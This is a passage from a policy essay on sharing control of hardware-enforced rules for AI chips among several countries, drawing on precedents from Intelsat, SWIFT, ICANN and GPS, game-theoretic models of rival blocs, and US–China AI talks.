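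American dominance declined as other countries joined. The permanent agreement of 1971 tied each member's investment, and therefore its votes, to its use of the satellites. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s. Comsat also lost its role as manager during the 1970s.

The 1971 agreement limited any one member of the board to 40% of the votes and divided the excess equally among the others. If the board could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed the support of either at least four members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, however few votes they had. The first rule alone would have given a member with 40% a veto, as in the example of A, B and C. The second removed that veto, because the member then needed at least three others to join it in blocking a decision.

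A founding power's dominance can therefore be made temporary without a new negotiation every few years, if votes are tied to something likely to spread to other members and a broad majority can overrule the largest member. This is the most encouraging precedent for a consortium that must start with one country dominant.

Differences between AI chips and satellites weaken the comparison. Intelsat's members jointly owned the network and all wanted more of its service, so members that used it more also invested more. A chip consortium would restrict equipment that its members own separately and use to compete. Votes based on use would give the most influence to the members with the most to lose from strict rules. It is also unclear whether computing power will spread as telephone traffic did. If the American share stayed near three-quarters, a formula based on use would preserve the American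 dominance that it was meant to end.

### SWIFT and the law of the place

SWIFT, which carries payment messages between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions, is a cooperative under Belgian law with its headquarters near Brussels. Its member institutions own it and elect its board, and no government has a vote, but ownership does not determine who controls it.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records of international payments to trace terrorist funds. SWIFT kept copies of its messages, including those between European banks, at a data centre in the United States, which made them subject to American subpoenas. The programme became public in 2006, and Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law. SWIFT later reorganised its network so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe. To obtain these messages,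 the United States then needed an agreement with the European Union. Under that agreement, which came into force in 2010, the EU police agency Europol checks American requests.

SWIFT must also obey EU law because its legal seat is in Belgium. In March 2012 the EU prohibited messaging services for Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them within days. It disconnected seven Russian banks in March 2022 after a similar EU ban. Neither disconnection required a vote by SWIFT's members.

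A consortium's voting rules therefore protect its members only against each other. A government can bypass them if it has legal power over the consortium's headquarters or a building where it keeps copies of its data. For a chip consortium, the equivalent of SWIFT's American data centre would be a server that stores location reports or licence applications.

If AI chips need signatures from several countries, a single government should find it harder to shut them off than to cut a bank off from SWIFT. SWIFT's management can disconnect a bank from its central network, so a government need only order one company to act. An order to the consortium's secretariat would obtain only the keys within that government's reach. However, a chip without a licence may stop working altogether, whereas a disconnected bank can still run its own computers and may find a slower way to send messages.

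### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names, such as those of websites, into the numbers computers use to find each other. Since 2010, a signing key at the top of this system has let computers check that its answers are genuine. ICANN, a non-profit based in California, keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia.

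About four times a year, ICANN's staff meet outside trustees at one of the sites to use the key. Each site has seven trustees, who are experts from the internet community in various countries. Each trustee holds a physical key to a deposit box containing a smart card, and the device works only with at least three of these cards. Seven other people hold cards for recovering the backup, which requires five of their cards. ICANN publishes the script of each ceremony beforehand and broadcasts the event, so that anyone can check whether the participants follow the script.

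These procedures let people who do not trust an operator check how it handles a key without owning or running the organisation. A chip consortium could copy most of this at little cost. Publishing the script and the recording would make it hard to add an extra signature unnoticed during a session.

The trustees have less control than their role suggests, because the deposit boxes and the devices are in ICANN's buildings. In February 2020 the lock on a safe failed, and a locksmith had to drill it open before the ceremony could take place. That April, when the pandemic prevented travel, trustees sent their keys to ICANN so that its staff could open the boxes while they watched remotely. The staff also produced nine months of signatures at once instead of three. ICANN had physical access to everything it needed, although it did all of this openly and nobody has shown any abuse.

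The comparison with AI chips fails mainly because the trustees check only that ICANN follows the procedure. They do not judge whether a particular country or company should keep its place on the internet. Key-holders for chips would have to make political decisions, sometimes based on secret intelligence that they could not discuss on a public broadcast. The root key is also an ordinary single key, so the ceremony has to enforce the threshold, whereas a chip that checks several separate signatures would enforce it directly.

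### What a charter would have to settle

Aarne and Petrie think that any agreement should cover only genuine threats to international security, and that members could write protections against abuse into their national laws or constitutions. Members and courts can judge decisions against a narrow purpose, but "security" can be interpreted broadly, so the charter also needs rules about who makes decisions and how others can challenge them.

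Appointments are the first place where one member can gain an advantage. Under the draft agreement, the Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her. Since the Council acts by consensus, one member can block the recall of a Director-General who favours it, or keep the post empty by rejecting every candidate. A better rule would require broad agreement to appoint but a smaller majority to dismiss, with a deputy from another bloc taking over automatically. Key-holders need more protection than managers, so removing one should require the approval of a panel outside the consortium as well as the higher signature threshold for changing the list of signers.

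An audit should cover the register of chips as well as the money. Others need a list of the chips' public keys to recognise a genuine chip, and the manufacturer would normally supply it. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. A chip on only one list would need an explanation. The consortium could also publish the number of licences it refused and every signed rule, with the names of the signatories. Scripts and recordings like ICANN's would show how the key-holders used their keys.

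Chip users need a way to appeal without going through their own government. Under the draft agreement, only states can raise a complaint, so a company has no remedy if its government does not want to offend the United States or China. An independent panel could hear such cases, but a licence may expire long before the panel reaches a decision. The charter could therefore give the panel a key valid only for short licences that keep an existing service running during the appeal. This power would need to exclude chips that pose an immediate danger, and it would need a time limit so that a guilty company could not use appeals to keep its service running indefinitely.

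The draft agreement's 30-day limit on emergency measures is a good model, with two additions. The Director-General should not be able to renew a measure for the same reason when it lapses, since otherwise a temporary rule could continue for years. The signed rule should also include its end date, so that chips automatically return to the previous rules instead of locking down.

Exit is harder, because a right to leave restrains an abusive consortium but also lets members escape the rules. The draft agreement allows a state to withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures they left out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or all new chips could need licences from several parties, who would stop signing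 for a state that left. The licensing measure conflicts with the low threshold that protects users from losing their licences. If one signature is enough, a departing state can sign for its own chips until the others remove its key. A charter would have to say when that key stops counting, and whether the state's hospitals and other existing services may continue under a baseline rule set.

The experience of SWIFT and ICANN shows why the charter must also specify where keys, chip reports and servers are located. No country should have enough keys on its territory to pass a restriction or block a licence, whatever the nationality of their holders. Backups count towards this limit, because police who raid a vault containing backups of three different keys obtain all three. Reports from chips should stay in their region of origin unless the charter allows a transfer, and each region needs landmark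 servers spread across more than one government's jurisdiction.

A treaty can protect the headquarters from searches and court orders, but the host country could still refuse visas, cut off the electricity or detain staff. A second office in another bloc should therefore have the source code, the software for building updates and enough trained people to take over. It would not need signing keys, because it would prepare updates and pass them to key-holders in other countries.

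## Why those who hold control might share it or keep it

A charter has no effect until the governments and companies that control AI chips agree to it. The critics' remaining premise is that they will not, because nobody gives up such a power. Control now rests mainly with the US government and Nvidia, and both have reasons to share it as well as reasons to keep it.

### What foreign buyers can refuse

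An off switch is of no use to a government if nobody buys the chips that contain it. Gomes cites the researcher Lennart Heim, who observes that a remote off switch could deter even allied countries from using such chips widely. Ansari also expects resistance, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, works with each state's consent and cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

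China has gone furthest in refusing. After its regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors in 2025, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. That September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another such chip. But China also wants customers for its own chips, so the security worry may have been partly a pretext.

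Most buyers cannot afford to do the same. Nvidia's tracking rule for neoclouds suggests that the company expects few of them to leave. China's president, Xi Jinping, has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These might reduce dependence on Western AI systems, but somebody would still have to supply the chips.

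Buyers may gain bargaining power as China's chips improve. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip development. Assessments of China's progress range from "generations behind" in key areas to near parity with recent Western designs. If the gap closes, the United States will lose leverage whether or not it shares control. A government that expected this might trade some of its power for a lasting vote while others still needed its chips, or use that power as much as possible while it lasted.

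### What manufacturers would gain

Gomes argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to different requirements in each market. If the United States, the European Union and China each demanded licences signed by their own authority, a manufacturer might have to build and test three versions of its chips. A common list of key-holders, agreed by all three, would let it sell the same chip in all three markets.

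The evidence that manufacturers face this problem is thin. Gomes points out that 42 US states introduced AI bills in 2025, but these bills deal with AI in general. Legislators enacted fewer than 10% of the bills that researchers tracked. The argument also supports having a single standard more than it supports sharing control of that standard. A standard controlled entirely by the US government would save manufacturers the same expense if foreign buyers accepted it.

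Shared signing would also benefit a manufacturer because its own government could not force it to issue an update without the other signers. The US government might object for this reason. Nvidia would want to repair ordinary firmware faults without asking several governments, so it might agree to share control of the guarantee processor but not of the rest of the chip.

Commercial interest alone probably won't produce the hardware. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that no company in the industry has the necessary combination of skills, resources and incentives. They propose a publicly backed three-year research programme costing about $30 million. They expect built-in verification to make wider chip exports possible, which would appeal to manufacturers. But they do not specify who would sign the updates, and exports could expand just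 as well if the US government were the only signer.

Gomes finds precedents for such a bargain in American export policy. Since 2007, the Validated End User programme has let approved foreign buyers who agree to monitoring receive certain sensitive goods without a separate licence for each purchase. A rule issued in January 2025 would have offered easier access to AI chips under similar conditions, but the government withdrew it that May. In August 2025, the government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. These cases show that the US government will relax a restriction to get something it wants. The government set the terms in each case, and buyers had no vote when it changed them.

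### Why rivals would want a say

China has little reason to accept limits on its AI chips if the United States alone can change them. Aarne and Petrie argue that a rule set requiring several states' signatures would give each of them a lasting say in how others use AI. This could also benefit the country in the lead, because a militarily strong state that was falling behind in AI might otherwise be tempted to use force before its advantage disappeared.

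Having a say in the rules is different from being assured that the other side is obeying them. Vice President JD Vance, asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses his answer to illustrate what it calls the assurance dilemma. Reliable verification could address Vance's worry without giving China a signing key. China would still need a key, or equivalent protection, before it accepted chips that could be disabled.

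Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also suggest that states could get subsidised access to the best AI models in return for not developing their own. Such an offer is worth less if the supplier can withdraw it. The hardware could let a state run a model on its own chips in a way that prevents the supplier from revoking access and the state from retraining the model.

### Why a government would rather sign alone

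The most obvious reason for a government to keep control is leverage. If other countries depend on its signature for chip licences, it can demand concessions on trade or foreign policy that have nothing to do with AI. A second signer with the power to issue licences could make the threat of withholding that signature useless.

Those who hold control might also keep it so that they can act quickly. Some designers want chips to accept new rules within minutes so that authorities can respond to an AI emergency. One agency with staff on duty might manage that, but five governments sharing control probably could not, unless they had agreed in advance on what each could do alone.

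Sharing control also makes it harder to keep secrets. If an intelligence service learns from an informant that a company is training a dangerous model, its government may want to stop the company's licences without explaining why. Other key-holders could reasonably refuse to act without evidence, and showing them the evidence might expose the informant. They might also warn the company, especially if it was one of their own.

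The US government's recent statements suggest that it still finds these reasons stronger than the case for sharing. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a summit of Pacific countries in November, he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," The Daily Jagran reported.

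### A model of two rival blocs

Suppose that two rival blocs overcame this reluctance and agreed on limits. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether either would then cheat. If one bloc breaks the agreement and the other finds out, both abandon the limits and race to build the most powerful AI. The model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1 and uses three other numbers:

- *U* is the value of winning the race, so *U* = 1.5 means that a bloc values victory one and a half times as much as cooperation.
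- *p* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both blocs, which is worth 0.
- *w* is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is also worth 0.

The expected value of cheating is *U* × (1 − *p*) × *w*, and a bloc does better by staying in the agreement if this is less than 1.

| Value of winning (*U*) | Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | First cheat's chance of winning (*w*) | Value of cheating | Better choice |
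|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 60% | 0.81 | Stay |
| 1.5 | 10% | 75% | 1.01 | Cheat, just |
| 1.5 | 12% | 75% | 0.99 | Stay, just |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | 1.08 | Cheat |
| 2 | 35% | 75% | 0.98 | Stay |

Aarne and Petrie conclude in their main text that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to sustain the agreement if *U* is 1.5 and *w* is at most 75%. The exact limit on *w* is 74%, as they state in their appendix.

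The appendix contains a more important error, which is its claim that cooperation is stable whatever the value of *w* if *p* is above 1/*U*. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/*U*, because even a bloc certain to win (*w* = 1) gains nothing by cheating if *U* × (1 − *p*) is less than 1. For *U* = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, and the printed formula's 67% makes cooperation look harder than it is. Both formulas give 50% at *U* = 2, and the printed threshold is too low when *U* is above 2. With *U* = 3, *p* = 40% and *w* = 90%, for example, the printed formula implies a stable agreement, but cheating is worth 1.62, which is more than the break-even value of 1.

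How much a government wants to win matters more in this model than how much it fears a catastrophe. Even with no risk of catastrophe (*p* = 0), the agreement holds at *U* = 1.5 as long as *w* is below two-thirds, but at *U* = 2 any advantage from cheating first breaks it. Aarne and Petrie base their 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They raise the figure because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous. But governments would act on their own estimates, and Trump told the summit in November that AI was "almost completely good".

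The model also sets the value of losing too low. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would rather be defeated by people than destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more than a catastrophe. If *U* is 1.5, *p* is 10%, *w* is 70% and losing is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.95 and the agreement holds. If losing is worth 0.3, cheating is worth 1.03 and the agreement fails.

### Bringing in the side that is ahead

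Aarne and Petrie base their calculation on two equal blocs that have already signed an agreement. A country that leads in AI, or controls the chips, has more to give up by joining. Aarne and Petrie discuss this only briefly, suggesting that the country that is behind could offer concessions.

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, with *U* still at 1.5 and *p* at 10%. Racing is then worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to its rival. The leader would refuse an equal agreement worth 1 to each, but the rival would gain enough from avoiding a race to offer better terms. A deal worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the rival would leave both better off than racing. On equal terms, the leader would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%.

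Aarne and Petrie do not specify the concession. It could be a trade deal, permission for the leader to run more chips, or extra votes, though extra votes would let the leader keep part of the control that the agreement was supposed to divide.

Their model also leaves out the option that the critics think governments will choose: the United States can try to keep selling chips that it alone controls. If it values that position at 1.3 and an agreement at 1, it loses by sharing control, even if a race would be worse than either. The option disappears if China refuses to buy such chips and can make or obtain others. The United States would then have to choose between a race and an agreement, as the model assumes. China's progress in chipmaking therefore gives the United States a reason to share control, but it also makes China less dependent on any agreement.

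The first holder may find it easier to share verification than enforcement. Under verification alone, a state that discovers cheating can respond immediately because its own chips are not locked, whereas enforced rules would limit its response. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification agreements to be more stable in most circumstances. The exception would be if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they do not find particularly plausible at present.

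### From one signer to several

If rivals will not agree at the start, one government could introduce the mechanism and share control later. In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) described how control could begin with one government or a small group and become more multilateral without anyone replacing the chips. This relies on updates that change who must sign, which he called "a quorum to change the quorum".

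The change could happen in two steps.

1. The chips leave the factory accepting restrictions signed by the United States alone. Washington then signs an update that adds Japan and the Netherlands and requires all three signatures for any later change.
2. The three countries sign another update that adds China and a bloc of smaller states. From then on, a restriction needs all five signatures.

After the first step, the United States can no longer impose a restriction alone, but it can still veto one. It keeps that veto after the second step, when China also has one. If the final rule required only three of the five signatures, the others could outvote the United States.

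The United States loses more at the start by sharing control of licences. If a signature from any one key-holder is enough to keep a chip running, the United States can no longer shut the chip down alone once Japan has a key. A government that wanted to keep this power might share control of the rules but continue to issue licences alone, leaving buyers exposed to the shutdowns they feared most.

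The cryptography makes the transfer possible but gives the first holder no reason to sign it. Foreign buyers can demand a share of control as a condition of buying, but they have less bargaining power once they have built their data centres around the chips, and the holder may then find reasons to postpone the transfer. A promise to share control later is therefore weak unless the holder expects to need something else from the buyers, such as future orders or their signatures on a treaty.

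Even a genuine transfer of control applies only to the chips that install the update, so a chip left in a warehouse would still be controlled by the original key. The new key-holders would need attestation reports to know how much control they had received.

### Commitments made before the sale

A manufacturer could build the transfer of control into a part of the chip that nobody can change, so that nobody has to trust the first holder to give it up. For example, the chip might accept restrictions from one government for three years, and after that accept only restrictions signed by at least three of five named key-holders. Buyers would know the transfer date before they paid. But somebody would have to choose the five key-holders in advance, and the list couldn't be corrected later.

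The manufacturer could instead leave the list open and fix only what the chip does if nobody has agreed on a list by the deadline. If the chip locked down, the first holder could threaten buyers with a shutdown unless they accepted its terms. If the chip stopped enforcing restrictions, the first holder would lose its power by delaying, so it would have a strong reason to share that power. But a rival that wanted no restrictions would have a reason to stall. Owners would also try to make the chip's clock run fast, so the clock would need as much protection as the keys.

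Dalrymple suggested commitments that the first holder can also make later. It could sign an update that permanently bans certain future rules, if engineers can define those rules precisely enough. This is easier to offer than a signing key, because the holder gives up only one use of its power.

GPS is a partial precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, when President Clinton ended the practice. In 2007 the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, so that no later president could use them to resume the practice. By then Europe was building its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on one controlled by the US military.

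The US government thus gave up a power over foreign GPS users by leaving it out of the hardware. But that power had become less useful, because the government had already developed ways to deny the signal in a particular region. The government also continued to run GPS alone, so the case shows that a government may permanently limit what it can do to others, but not that it will share control with them.

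### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls them the AI Dialogue. Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

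The planned agenda concerned AI models more than chips. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected arrangements for reporting incidents, but no comprehensive agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

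AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting.

News reports of the September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting do not mention hardware verification or joint control of chips. They mention chips mainly as a source of conflict. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent said the United States would restrict their sale to China.

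Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, but he sees the talks as a way to build confidence. Hardware verification might become relevant if the two countries agreed on a limit they could not check by other means. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions could be such a limit, but it would be hard to determine from a chip whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice.
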